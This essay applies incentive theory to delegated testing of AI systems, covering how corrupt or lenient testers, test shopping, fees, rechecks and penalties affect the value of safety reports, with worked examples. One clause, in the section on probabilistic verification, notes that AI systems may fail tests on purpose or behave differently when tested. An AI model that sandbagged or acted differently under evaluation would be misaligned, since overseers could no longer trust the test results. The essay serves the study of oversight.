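# Delegated testing of AI systems when the testers can be corrupted

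## Who takes part in delegated testing, and where do their interests conflict?

In delegated testing, one party has to make a decision about a product, a company or a person but cannot judge it alone, so it relies on a test that someone else carries out. Investors rely on accountants to audit a company's books, and environmental regulators rely on outside auditors to measure a factory's emissions. Governments and customers now rely on outside organisations to find out whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe enough to release or buy. The tests cost money and sometimes give the wrong answer. The tester may also gain from a particular answer, so the party that relies on the report must decide how much to trust it.

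Economists treat this as part of principal-agent theory, the study of how one party can get another to act in its interest without seeing everything the other does. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, describes three layers, with a principal at the top, an agent at the bottom whose work is being assessed, and a supervisor between them whose only job is to gather information about the agent. One of his examples is a government, its defence department and a defence contractor. Another is a bank, an auditor and a firm being sold. His main concern was that the supervisor and the agent can collude against the principal.

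### The parties and the order of moves

The *principal* is the party that must decide on the system, such as a regulator that grants licences, a hospital that buys software or an agency that acts for the public. The *developer* made the system and gains if it passes. The *tester* runs the test and reports the result. An *overseer* checks the tester's work. The principal can do this itself or leave it to a separate body. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke a tester's accreditation. The proposal is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

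The developer first builds the system and learns things about it that the principal does not know, such as how it did in internal trials. Then either the principal or the developer chooses a tester and agrees a fee. The tester may be called a "third party" in both cases, since *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that some people apply the label to a consultant hired by the company under test. The tester examines the system, sees a result and sends a report, which the principal reads before deciding what to do.

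The principal sees only the tester's report, which can differ from what the tester saw. A recheck may later expose a false report. An accident may also expose one, but only when an unsafe system passed and went on to do visible harm. A safe system that failed is usually not deployed, so nobody finds out that it was safe.

A tester and the agent being tested can make a secret deal before or after the test. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes an early agreement, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look, from a later one to misrepresent what the supervisor found. A tester who was paid not to look can still write a report that contains no false statements.

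The principal formally keeps the right to decide. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish this formal authority from real authority, which is effective control over decisions, and argue that real authority depends on who has the information. A regulator who cannot critically evaluate a test result, and so approves whatever passes, has given real authority to the tester.

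### Why principals delegate at all

Given these risks, a principal might prefer to run the test itself, or to make the developer run it and publish the outcome. Developers have the best access to their own systems. But *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter from the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), says that "entities evaluating themselves may be more forgiving than external evaluators" and concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough.

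A shortage of skill makes in-house testing difficult. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, give the example of a test for whether a language model would help a novice to engineer a pathogen. Building the test can require biology specialists, people who know how to draw out a model's hidden abilities, and sometimes classified data. The classified data may be usable only within government, while private firms often attract the specialists.

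Much of the information a principal would want about an AI company's safeguards is confidential for good reason, as Brundage and colleagues note, and takes an expert to interpret. An outside tester bound to secrecy can examine this information and publish only the conclusion.

When the American government's AI safety institute took on Scale AI as an outside evaluator, the company argued that without such testers governments would have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be expensive and too slow to meet demand. Scale AI has a financial interest in this argument because it sells the service, but the shortage of public capacity is real. Raji and colleagues cite a 2022 bill in Congress that called for 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission because the agency lacked the staff to audit algorithms.

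Developers have their own reasons to invite testers in. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, lists confirming safety claims, gaining independent methods and adding expertise. These aims overlap with the principal's until the tester finds something that would delay a release.

Testers need to understand the technology, but people who do have often worked for the firms that make it. Brundage and colleagues observe that many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that need auditing, and that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors.

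### Five ways a report can be wrong

*Honest error.* A competent tester with no stake in the result can still miss something important. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, regularly tested commercial face-recognition software for years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it therefore missed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. The omission lasted until outside researchers published their own audit. Raji and colleagues attribute the failure to limited capacity and do not suggest bad faith. A fine would not have fixed this kind of error, which requires a better test or another tester whose different method makes it unlikely to miss the same things.

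A tester may put in too little effort, because careful testing is expensive and the principal sees the report but not the hours of work behind it. Raji and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration, in judging AI-enabled medical devices, largely deferred to the companies' own benchmarks on limited, retrospective data. Better measuring tools do not help if the tester doesn't use them. Whether an agency in that position lacks staff or diligence, the principal can respond by making effort visible and rewarding it. It can ask for the raw records, pay according to how broad the test is, or plant a known fault in the system and see whether the tester finds it.

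A tester who has worked with a developer for years may become unconsciously biased towards it and write a flattering report that the tester believes is true. Frederic Scherer, an economist who studied American weapons procurement in the 1960s, warned of "serious problems of bias" when people deeply involved in a programme also judge its performance. He proposed a separate board to evaluate defence programmes, a remedy Tirole quotes with approval. Threats work poorly on testers who think they are telling the truth. It works better to rotate staff or to hide from testers whose system they are testing. Tirole similarly sees the anonymous review of journal articles as a way to limit the relationship between author and referee to a single interaction.

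A corrupt tester knows the true result but reports a different one in return for a benefit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Random mistakes would have fallen on both sides of the true value, but these errors favored the client, which points to a motive and suggests changing the auditors' incentives. When the researchers did so in a two-year experiment, the reports became more truthful and the plants polluted less.

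*Extortion.* The tester can also threaten to fail a safe system unless the developer pays. The best evidence comes from driving licences in Delhi, where the examiner corresponds to the tester and the applicant to the developer. In *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2006) followed 822 applicants, randomly assigning some to receive free driving lessons and others to be offered a bonus for getting a licence quickly. They then gave those who obtained a licence a surprise independent road test. Among applicants who started by taking the official test, about 35 percent failed at the first attempt, and good drivers failed as often as bad ones. Close to three quarters of all participants hired a go-between, and only 12 percent of those who did ever took the official test.

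The researchers saw no examiner take money directly. They infer from the pattern that examiners failed people arbitrarily to push them towards the go-betweens, which required no spoken threat. Skilled drivers therefore paid for licences they were already qualified to hold. Bad drivers also bought licences, and 69 percent of the group with the bonus failed the surprise test. The go-betweens had much less success with applicants who could not prove their age or address. The researchers suggest that an examiner's superiors could cross-check documents but not the ability to drive.

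Honest developers need protection from extortion, through an appeal or an independent retest, and some measures against bribery make extortion worse. *Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) illustrates this with a traffic policeman. Rewarding him for every driver he reports makes him less willing to take a bribe from someone who ran a red light, but it also gives him a reason to accuse someone who did not. An AI evaluator who earned a bonus for each dangerous flaw they reported would have the same incentives.

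Remedies also conflict with each other. A developer who can switch testers is hard to extort, but the same freedom permits *test shopping*, the search for the tester most likely to pass the system. The principal therefore has to judge whether extortion or test shopping is more likely before it chooses a remedy.

### Why a bribe need not be cash, or illegal

In the theory, a bribe is any benefit that a developer gives a tester in return for a false report. Tirole argued that the benefit will usually not be money, because a payment is evidence. If a contractor pays an official and someone finds out, the bribe is easy to prove. If the contractor instead hires the official two years later, it can always say that it wanted a talented employee, which is sometimes true, so the principal may know about the job offer and still be unable to show what it was for.

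Repeat business is the most ordinary of these benefits. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that an outside evaluator who needs a steady flow of work from AI companies has a reason to keep them content with favourable assessments. No one has to propose a deal, because the tester knows who decides on next year's contract. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had the same incentive to please Enron before both collapsed, as did the rating agencies with the banks whose mortgage securities failed in 2008.

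Brundage and colleagues want to bring safeguards into AI auditing that address several ways an auditor can gain from being lenient. They would restrict the sale of non-audit services, because consulting work can reward a lenient audit. They would impose cooling-off periods on people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, because a future job can also be a reward. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they examine, because a favourable report may raise the value of the shares. For repeat business, they look to rules elsewhere that treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. They doubt that AI auditors could stay below such a threshold, because there are so few frontier companies.

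Outside testers of AI systems depend on the developer's goodwill for access, which most testers in other fields do not. Raji and colleagues compared audit schemes in fields from finance to nursing homes and found that every one gave the auditor some way to reach confidential information. Outside testers of AI products had no such arrangement. When access is at the developer's discretion, the developer can give more of it to testers it likes and less to the rest. A legal right of access would remove that discretion.

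None of these benefits is unlawful in itself, and as far as anyone can show, most testers who receive them report honestly. A *conflict of interest* is a stake in the result that could sway the tester, whether or not it does. Corruption begins when the tester misreports its findings in exchange for the benefit.

Neither side of a secret deal can take the other to court for breaking it. Tirole argued that such deals can survive when the parties expect to deal with each other for years, because they can then reward loyalty and punish betrayal without a contract. Long relationships, which many economists had praised for building trust and saving costs, therefore also make collusion easier to sustain. He saw the use of outside consultants as one response. Consultants work with any single firm only briefly, which leaves little time to return a favour, but they are expensive and often see less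 than an insider would.

### The basic concepts of incentive theory

The principal lacks two kinds of information. *Hidden quality* is a fact, fixed before the parties make a deal, that one party knows and another does not, such as whether the system is safe or whether a tester is honest. *Hidden action* is something a party does unseen after the deal is made, such as skipping half the test cases. Screening candidates can help with hidden quality but does little about hidden action, since a tester who was diligent when interviewed can still neglect the work later.

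An *incentive constraint* requires that a party do at least as well by acting as the principal wants as by doing anything else open to it. Tirole illustrates it with a production engineer who samples a worker's output for faulty pieces. If the firm can observe every payment between the two, a flat salary is enough to get a truthful report, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. Once the worker can pay the engineer in secret, the flat salary fails, since even a small favour gives the engineer a reason to lie. In this example the firm then learns nothing from the engineer, however much it pays. Tirole warns that the result is extreme. It depends on the firm having no other sign of quality, and a firm that later sees some evidence of how the pieces perform can tie the engineer's pay to that.

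A *participation constraint* requires that a party prefer taking part in the arrangement to staying out. The tester's fee must cover the cost of the work and match what the tester could earn elsewhere, after allowing for the chance of a penalty. Where testing is voluntary, the developer also has a participation constraint, so a test protects nobody if it is so harsh or intrusive that no developer submits to it.

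*Commitment* is the ability to bind oneself to a later action that one may not want to take when the time comes. Suppose a regulator announces that it will recheck one report in five, and the threat makes every tester honest. The rechecks then cost money and find nothing, so the regulator is tempted to drop them. Testers who foresee this have little reason to fear the announcement. A statute or a budget reserved for rechecks can provide the commitment that a policy statement lacks.

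*Limited liability* is a cap, set by a party's wealth or by law, on what that party can be made to pay. Khalil and colleagues remark that without such a cap their problem would disappear. The principal could threaten a shirking agent with an unlimited punishment and offer the supervisor a large reward for exposing him. No agent would then dare to shirk, so the principal would never have to carry out the punishment or pay the reward. This argument relies on their model's assumption that the supervisor can never produce proof of shirking against an agent who did the work. Real tests sometimes go wrong by accident, so an unlimited penalty for a false pass would eventually fall on an honest tester, and a tester who expected that would decline the job.

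## How much is a test report worth if the tester may be corrupt?

A test report is worth something to a principal only if it can change what the principal does. Even an honest tester sometimes passes an unsafe system, so we first account for honest mistakes and then add corruption. We use the same example here and in the theory that comes later. The figures are illustrative, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

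### What an honest report is worth

Suppose 30 percent of the systems developers submit are unsafe. The test passes 95 percent of safe systems and 10 percent of unsafe ones. The principal's payoff is 10 for releasing a safe system, −100 for releasing an unsafe one, and 0 for refusing a system.

Without a test, the principal would do best to refuse every system, because releasing them all would bring an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23 per system.

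Now let an honest tester examine 1,000 systems. Of the 700 safe ones, 665 pass. Of the 300 unsafe ones, 30 pass. So 695 systems pass in all, and 30 of them are unsafe, which is 4.3 percent. This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hidden fact after a piece of evidence by comparing how often the evidence turns up when the fact is true and when it is false:

P(unsafe, given a pass) = (0.3 × 0.10) / (0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.695 ≈ 4.3%

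The 4.3 percent is the chance that a system that passed the test is unsafe. People often confuse it with the 10 percent in the description of the test, which is the chance that an unsafe system passes. The 4.3 percent also depends on what share of the submitted systems are unsafe. If half were unsafe, a system that passed the same test would have a 9.5 percent chance of being unsafe.

That difference matters because the principal's break-even point lies between the two probabilities. Releasing a system with a probability p of being unsafe has an expected payoff of 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p, which is positive only when p is below 1/11, about 9.1 percent. At 4.3 percent, the principal should release systems that pass. At 9.5 percent, it should refuse every system, including those that pass, so even a perfectly honest tester's report would be worthless.

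In the running example, the principal gains 0.665 × 10 from safe systems that pass and loses 0.03 × 100 on unsafe ones that pass, for a net gain of 3.65 per system. Without the test it would get 0, so the test is worth 3.65 and the principal should pay no more than that for it. A test that never erred would be worth 7. False passes account for 3 of the 3.35 difference and false fails for 0.35, even though false fails are slightly more common.

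### When some testers pass everything

Let a share c of testers be corrupt and turn every fail into a pass. How large c is depends on the chance of exposure and on the penalty, but here it is simply a given number. A principal who acts on a corrupt tester's report is in effect releasing systems untested, which is worth −23. Since the principal cannot tell the two kinds of tester apart, following the reports is worth the average of the two cases:

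(1 − c) × 3.65 + c × (−23) = 3.65 − 26.65c

| Share of corrupt testers | Systems that pass | Passed systems that are unsafe | Value of releasing whatever passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.5% | 4.3% | 3.65 |
| 5% | 71.0% | 6.1% | 2.32 |
| 10% | 72.6% | 7.9% | 0.99 |
| 13.7% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 30% | 78.7% | 14.1% | −4.35 |

The value of the reports reaches zero at c = 3.65 / 26.65, or about 14 percent. Above this share, the principal should ignore the reports and refuse every system. At c = 30 percent, a pass still lowers the chance that a system is unsafe from 30 percent to 14 percent, but that is not low enough to justify a release. This also harms developers of safe systems, because they can no longer prove that their systems are safe, even with an honest tester.

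A fail, however, is just as informative when the tester may be corrupt. Only honest testers report fails, so a system that gets one is unsafe about 89 percent of the time, whatever the value of c.

The critical share depends heavily on how much harm an unsafe system does if released. If the harm is 50 instead of 100, the honest test is worth 5.15 and the principal can tolerate up to 39 percent corrupt testers. If the harm is 200, the honest test is worth 0.65 and barely 1 percent of corrupt testers is enough to make the reports useless, so the principal needs almost all testers to be honest.

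Below the critical share, each percentage point of corruption that the principal removes is worth about 0.27 per system. A reduction that leaves the share above the critical level is worth nothing. For example, if c falls from 30 to 20 percent, the principal still refuses every system. A partial clean-up of a very corrupt testing market can therefore cost money without changing any decision.

The principal also cannot infer c from the pass rate. With 30 percent of testers corrupt, 78.7 percent of systems pass. The pass rate would be the same if every tester were honest and only 19 percent of submissions were unsafe. The principal would then gain 5.75 per system by trusting the testers. To distinguish the two cases, it needs other evidence about the systems that passed.

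*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) finds a similar collapse when the interested party also designs the report. In its example, a head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a study of the economy from the central bank. The bank sometimes reports honestly and otherwise sends whatever message the leader wants. The economy is as likely to be good as bad, and the firm makes a large investment only if it puts the chance of a good economy at three quarters or more. If the bank is honest less than two thirds of the time, no study can persuade the firm to make that investment. The leader's average result drops from 4/3 to 1 as soon as the bank's chance of being honest falls below two thirds.

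More surprisingly, the firm in their example can gain from distrust. When the bank is fully honest, the leader commissions a vague study that is just favourable enough, and the firm earns no more than it would without a study. When the bank is honest only two thirds of the time, the leader has to commission a fully revealing study to be believed, and the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

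A developer who designs its own test might likewise accept a stricter one if testers had a bad reputation, but a principal who can only release or refuse would gain nothing from it. The firm gains only because it has a middle option, a small investment. In the running example, a developer free to design an honest test would pass every safe system and 23 percent of unsafe ones, which gives the principal a payoff of exactly 0. Distrust would force the developer to make the test stricter, but only enough to bring the principal's payoff back to 0.

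### Why longer tests do not help much

A principal worried about bad reports may ask for more test items. This works if the tester is honest, because random errors cancel out over many items. Both error rates fall, and the value of the test rises from 3.65 towards 7.

A corrupt tester discards the results from the extra test items. If the test never erred, the reports would be worth 7 − 30c, so they would become worthless once c passed 23 percent. At c = 30 percent, 11 percent of passed systems would still be unsafe, and the principal would still refuse everything. The extra items help by raising the critical share from 14 to 23 percent, but they cannot make up for testers who misreport what they found.

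A corrupt tester's errors all go in the same direction, as they did in the Gujarat pollution readings, so more readings from the same tester do not average them out. Adding a second tester with no link to the first would be more useful than having the first tester run another hundred items.

### Test shopping

The share c is the chance that a tester picked at random is corrupt, but developers may be able to pick their own. Suppose that 5 percent of testers are corrupt, that a developer whose system fails can try another tester, and that the principal sees only the pass. An unsafe system has a 14.5 percent chance of passing with any one tester, a 27 percent chance of passing at least once in two attempts, and a 37 percent chance in three. The value of the reports falls from 2.32 with one attempt to about −1.1 with two.

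Shopping for a favorable report makes reports less reliable even when every tester is honest, provided their errors are independent. If each tester has a 10 percent false-pass rate, an unsafe system tested by three of them has a 27 percent chance of passing at least once, which again makes the reports worthless.

Test reports are worth less if developers know which testers are corrupt. Nearly all the loss from corruption comes from unsafe systems, so the loss depends mainly on the share of unsafe systems that reach a corrupt tester. If a third of them do, and safe systems go to honest testers, the value of the reports is 3.65 − 27/3 = −5.35, even if only one tester in twenty is corrupt. A single corrupt firm with enough capacity could test every unsafe system in the market.

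Developers have the most reason to keep testing when their first result is disappointing. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models this choice with drug companies in mind. Companies must register some trials in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but they can run others after approval, and they sometimes conceal or delay the results even though the law requires them to report every trial. In the paper's example, the audience responds strongly if it thinks the chance that the product is good is above two thirds, moderately if the chance is between one third and two thirds, and not at all below that. A company whose first experiment leaves the chance at one half gains from running another, while a company at three quarters stops because the audience already responds strongly.

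This result is about incentives and doesn't show how often developers shop around. It suggests a remedy: require developers to register every test before it starts and disclose every result, so that the principal could see any failed tests as well as the pass.

### Fees that keep bad systems away

So far, developers have submitted their systems regardless of what they knew about them. But a developer usually has some idea of its system's quality, and the terms of the test can make use of that knowledge before there are any results. If developers must pay to be tested, those who expect to fail have a reason not to submit their systems.

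Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, work this out for a drug company that knows whether its drug is effective and a regulator that does not. The company pays for a trial and earns a profit only if the regulator approves the drug. An ineffective drug is not worth testing if

false-pass rate × profit from approval ≤ cost of being tested

or, put another way, if the false-pass rate is no higher than the cost divided by the profit.

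The same test can become unreliable as the profit from passing it grows. In one example, a trial costs $10 million, and 5 percent of ineffective drugs and 80 percent of effective ones pass. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug can expect only $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial and every approved drug works. If approval brings $1 billion, the same company can expect $50 million and runs the trial. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs would then be ineffective. Lowering the false-pass rate to 0.5 percent would make it unprofitable again to test a drug the company knows is ineffective.

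*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) credits the economist Aleksey Tetenov with being the first, in 2016, to bound the false-pass rate by a ratio of cost to profit for companies that are indifferent to risk. Companies that dislike risk are easier to deter, as Bates and colleagues note, but some with good products may be deterred too.

Bates and colleagues also apply the condition to simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming that trials cost $50 million in total. If the agency requires two successful trials, a placebo has a 0.0625 percent chance of approval. A company that tested one would expect to lose $44 million even if approval were worth $10 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, the chance rises to 4.94 percent and the same company would expect to gain $444 million. They describe this rule as looser than the FDA's usual practice,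 but cite aducanumab, which the agency approved after only one of two trials produced a statistically significant result.

These figures probably overstate the temptation. They leave out lawsuits, lost reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for a doubtful drug, and they are based on unusually low trial costs. Tetenov concluded that for an average drug, a false-pass rate of up to 15 percent would still deter bluffing.

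A principal often does not know how much a developer stands to earn. Bates and colleagues suggest capping the profit according to the strength of the evidence. The cap equals the cost of the trial multiplied by a score, called an *e-value*, which must average no more than 1 for an ineffective product. A company with an ineffective product then cannot expect to earn back the cost of the trial, however large the market is. A company with strong evidence can still earn far more than it spent.

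### Setting the fee in the running example

With honest testers, an unsafe system has a 10 percent chance of passing, so a fee above 10 percent of the developer's profit deters developers who know their systems are unsafe. A developer with a safe system will pay up to 95 percent of its profit. If the fee works perfectly, developers submit only safe systems, and the test is worth 6.65 to the principal instead of 3.65, not counting the fee. The fee also discourages shopping if the developer must pay again for each attempt.

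A deposit that the developer forfeits only if it fails the test can also deter unsafe developers, and it costs safe ones less than a fee does. An unsafe developer stays away if the deposit is more than a ninth of its profit. A safe developer fails only 5 percent of the time, so a deposit of that size costs it an average of about 0.6 percent of its profit, compared with 10 percent for the fee. But the developer must have the money at the start, which is difficult for a small firm.

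Neither works as well on a developer that is unsure whether its system is safe. If the fee is 20 percent of profit, a developer will submit any system it thinks has less than an 88 percent chance of being unsafe. To deter every developer that thinks its system is more likely unsafe than safe, the fee would have to be about 53 percent of profit.

Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, deal with such uncertainty by offering developers a menu of contracts, each with a pass mark, a fee and a reward for passing. The principal can set the terms so that confident developers choose a lenient test and doubtful ones choose a strict one, which reveals what each developer believes. Shi and colleagues show that the extra cost over a single contract can be made as small as the principal likes, because a lenient test is itself an attractive reward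 for a confident developer. The general result requires control over all three terms, so a regulator who cannot change what approval is worth in the market has far less room to design such a menu.

Fees can also be too high and pass marks too strict. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) let companies choose whether to enter a trial and how large to make it. They find the pass mark at which a company whose product is only as good as existing ones would just break even. At any stricter mark, no inferior product enters, so tightening it further prevents no false passes and drives away good products with modest revenue.

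Hossain and colleagues use rough public figures for cancer drugs to estimate a critical false-pass rate of between 10 and 20 percent for a drug with revenue of about 5 billion dollars. The FDA commonly uses 5 percent, which in their model suits drugs with about median revenue. A regulator may not notice the harm, since companies that stay away leave no failed trial behind. Hossain and colleagues leave falsified results out of their model, arguing that falsification carries high legal and reputational risks.

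### How corruption weakens the screen

All these schemes rely on unsafe systems being much less likely to pass than safe ones. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) generalizes this idea. It describes a test by its *type-dependent pass rates*, the probability that each type of applicant passes if it tries. Any type can also fail on purpose, which matters for AI systems that behave differently under test. The principal chooses a test based on the type the applicant claims to be. The best test for a claim, if one exists, is the one that truthful claimants are most likely to pass and everyone else is most likely to fail.

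Tests are not always so easy to rank. Ball and Kattwinkel call test A more discerning than test B for safe systems if the principal can adjust the scores on A so that safe systems have the same chance of passing as on B and unsafe systems have no better chance than on B. The principal can then achieve with A whatever it could achieve with B.

Corruption is an adjustment of this kind because it leaves every pass unchanged and turns a share c of the fails into passes. An honest test is therefore always more discerning than its corrupted version. In Ball and Kattwinkel's own model, the principal runs the test, so no tester can corrupt the result.

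In the running example, corruption raises an unsafe system's chance of passing from 10 percent to 10 + 90c percent. At c = 30 percent, that chance is 37 percent, while a safe system's chance rises only from 95 to 96.5 percent. If bribes are free, the fee needed to keep out unsafe systems rises from 10 to 37 percent of profit, and the deposit from 11 to 59 percent. If a corrupt tester instead charged half the profit for each false pass, a fee of 23.5 percent would be enough.

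Corruption also makes it harder to set one fee for developers of different sizes. With honest testers, a fixed fee of 1 million dollars works for any developer whose profit from approval is between about 1.05 million and 10 million. Safe developers stay away if their profit would be below that range, and unsafe ones enter if theirs would be above it. If 30 percent of testers are corrupt, the upper limit drops to 2.7 million.

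A test that deters developers of unsafe systems can suddenly stop doing so. When the fee is 20 percent of profit and fewer than 11 percent of testers are corrupt, developers who know their systems are unsafe stay away. The corrupt testers then have nothing to hide, and the test is worth about 6.7 to the principal. Once the corrupt share passes 11 percent, those developers all enter at once and the value falls to about 0.7. A principal who had seen only safe systems until then would have had no warning.

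A bigger deposit would restore the screen, but it would also let a corrupt tester demand larger bribes. A developer that has paid an ordinary fee will offer at most its profit from approval to turn a fail into a pass. A developer that would also lose a deposit will offer up to that profit plus the deposit. A tester who threatens to fail a safe system can demand the same amount.

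## How high must the detection probability and the penalty be?

Whether a tester takes a bribe depends partly on what the developer offers and what both would lose if someone found out. The principal has little control over the offer, but it can make discovery more likely or increase the resulting losses.

### When no bribe suits both sides

Suppose a system has failed its test and only the tester and the developer know. A false pass is worth G to the developer. Someone later exposes the false report with probability q, the detection probability. The developer then pays a penalty D, which includes any profit it loses if the principal withdraws the pass. The tester pays a penalty T and also loses W, the future income from testing beyond what it could earn elsewhere.

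The developer will offer a bribe of at most G − qD, and the tester will accept nothing below q(T + W). If the developer's maximum is no higher than the tester's minimum, no bribe leaves both of them better off. Rearranging gives the no-bribery condition:

G ≤ q × (D + T + W) = q × S

Here S is the total the two would lose. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, derive the same condition for an inspector who has caught an offender and can either report him or take a bribe. In their model, G is the fine the offender avoids, minus any reward the inspector would have earned for reporting him.

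Only the sum of the two penalties matters, because the developer and the tester can adjust the bribe to shift the burden between them. Suppose the developer gains 20 from a false report (G), the probability of detection is 14 percent (q), and the penalties total 100 (S). The expected penalty is 14, so the pair gains 6 overall. If the tester bears 70 of the 100, it needs a bribe of at least 9.8, and the developer will pay up to 15.8. If the tester bears all 100, it needs at least 14, and the developer will pay up to 20. If they split the 6 equally, each gets 3 in both cases, with a bribe of 12.8 in the first and 17 in the second.

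The principal can therefore put the penalty on whichever party can pay it. A small testing firm may have little to lose, while the developer it tests may be worth a thousand times as much. Fining the developer makes the tester harder to bribe, even if the tester pays nothing.

This reasoning assumes that the inspector and the offender bargain freely. Polinsky and Shavell note that the inspector may misjudge how much the offender can pay and ask for too much, or may take the money and then demand more. They also describe ways around the second problem, such as the inspector giving the offender the evidence or agreeing never to collect it. The condition is therefore cautious, since some bribes that would suit both sides will fail anyway.

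Deterrence depends on what the people who make the deal stand to lose. If an employee of the testing firm takes the bribe and the firm pays the fine, the fine deters the employee only to the extent that the firm punishes them in turn, for example by firing them.

### Paying testers enough to have something to lose

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) argues that paying enforcers well makes bribery less attractive to them if they lose their post when caught. W is the income that a corrupt enforcer would lose.

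Suppose a tester earns 2 a year more than it could elsewhere and expects this to last ten years. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the extra pay is worth about 12 today. If q is 14 percent, the risk of losing it offsets only 1.7 of a bribe. Deterring a bribe worth 20 through pay alone would take about 23 a year in extra pay. If q were 70 percent, less than 5 a year would be enough. High pay therefore deters bribery much better when combined with frequent rechecks than when used instead of them.

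The principal need not bear the whole cost of the premium. Becker and Stigler pointed out that the principal can recover the money by charging an entrance fee for the post, which for testers could be an accreditation fee. The fee acts as a deposit that the tester earns back through years of honest work, but like a developer's deposit, it is hard on small firms. A tester close to retirement has little future pay to lose, unless the principal holds some pay back as a pension.

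W includes only income that the tester keeps by being honest. If a developer chooses its own tester, repeat business from that developer counts as part of the bribe.

### Working out the numbers

In the running example, an overseer rechecks 20 percent of passes, and a recheck has a 70 percent chance of exposing a false one. The detection probability is therefore 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. If G is 20, S must be at least 20 / 0.14, or about 143.

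If the law or the parties' wealth caps the penalty S at 50, the detection probability q must be 40 percent, and the overseer must recheck 57 percent of passes. The table gives other combinations, assuming that each recheck costs 2 and that testers are honest, so 69.5 percent of submitted systems pass.

| Total penalty S | Detection probability needed | Share of passes to recheck | Recheck cost per submitted system |
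|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | impossible | – |
| 29 | 70% | 100% | 1.39 |
| 50 | 40% | 57% | 0.79 |
| 100 | 20% | 29% | 0.40 |
| 143 | 14% | 20% | 0.28 |
| 400 | 5% | 7% | 0.10 |

An honest report is worth 3.65 to the principal, and the rechecks cost less than a quarter of that even when S is capped at 50. If the cap is below about 29, no number of rechecks is enough, because each one misses 30 percent of false passes. The principal then needs a more accurate recheck or a way to raise the penalty.

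The table also shows that the savings from higher penalties shrink quickly. Raising S from 50 to 143 saves about 0.5 per system, while raising it from 143 to 400 saves less than 0.2.

Developers differ in how much they gain from a pass, so a single recheck rate protects some systems better than others. With S at 50, rechecking 57 percent of passes deters bribes for any system worth up to 20 to its developer. A system worth 30 needs a rate of 86 percent, and no recheck rate is high enough for one worth more than 35. The overseer should therefore recheck the most profitable systems most often, unless penalties rise with profit.

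### False alarms

Rechecks can also lead the overseer to punish honest testers. Suppose the overseer rechecks 20 percent of honest passes and wrongly punishes the tester in 5 percent of those rechecks. The tester is then punished for 1 percent of its honest passes. If the tester's own penalty is 100, it expects to lose 1 on each honest pass, so its fee for a system it honestly passes must be 1 higher to make the work worthwhile.

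Much of that 5 percent could come from ordinary mistakes. In the running example, 4.3 percent of the systems that honest testers pass are unsafe. If rechecks find 70 percent of those and the overseer cannot tell an error from a lie, the overseer will treat 3 percent of honest passes as lies because of mistakes alone.

When bribery is rare, most testers condemned by a recheck are innocent. If 2 percent of passes involve a bribe, 1.4 percent of rechecked passes lead to a correct condemnation and 4.9 percent to a wrongful one, so more than three quarters of the condemned testers are innocent. If the penalties deter all bribery, every condemned tester is innocent. A court that understood this would be reluctant to impose a ruinous fine on the basis of one recheck.

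Changing the mix of penalties and rechecks does not reduce the average loss from false alarms. When S is just high enough to deter bribes, honest developers and testers together expect to lose 20 × 5 / 70, or about 1.4 per pass, whether S is 50 or 5,000. A higher penalty makes wrongful punishment rarer but proportionally more severe. Only a more accurate recheck reduces the average loss.

False alarms also affect what honest testers report. If the overseer rechecks only passes, a tester who expects to lose 1 by reporting a pass loses nothing by reporting a fail. The tester then has a reason to fail borderline systems, and each safe system it fails costs the principal 10. A higher fee does not help, because the tester receives it whether it reports a pass or a fail. To counter this incentive, the overseer would have to recheck some fails as well.

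### Should the penalty be as high as possible?

The no-bribery condition seems to imply that a principal should set enormous penalties and hardly ever recheck, because rechecks cost money and announcing a larger fine costs almost nothing. Stigler (1974) argues in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that deterrence depends on the probability of punishment multiplied by its size, and that the size is often cheap to raise. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove a version of this in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* for agencies that audit people's claims. If the penalty for a false claim doubles, the agency can save money by halving its audits without changing anyone's incentives.

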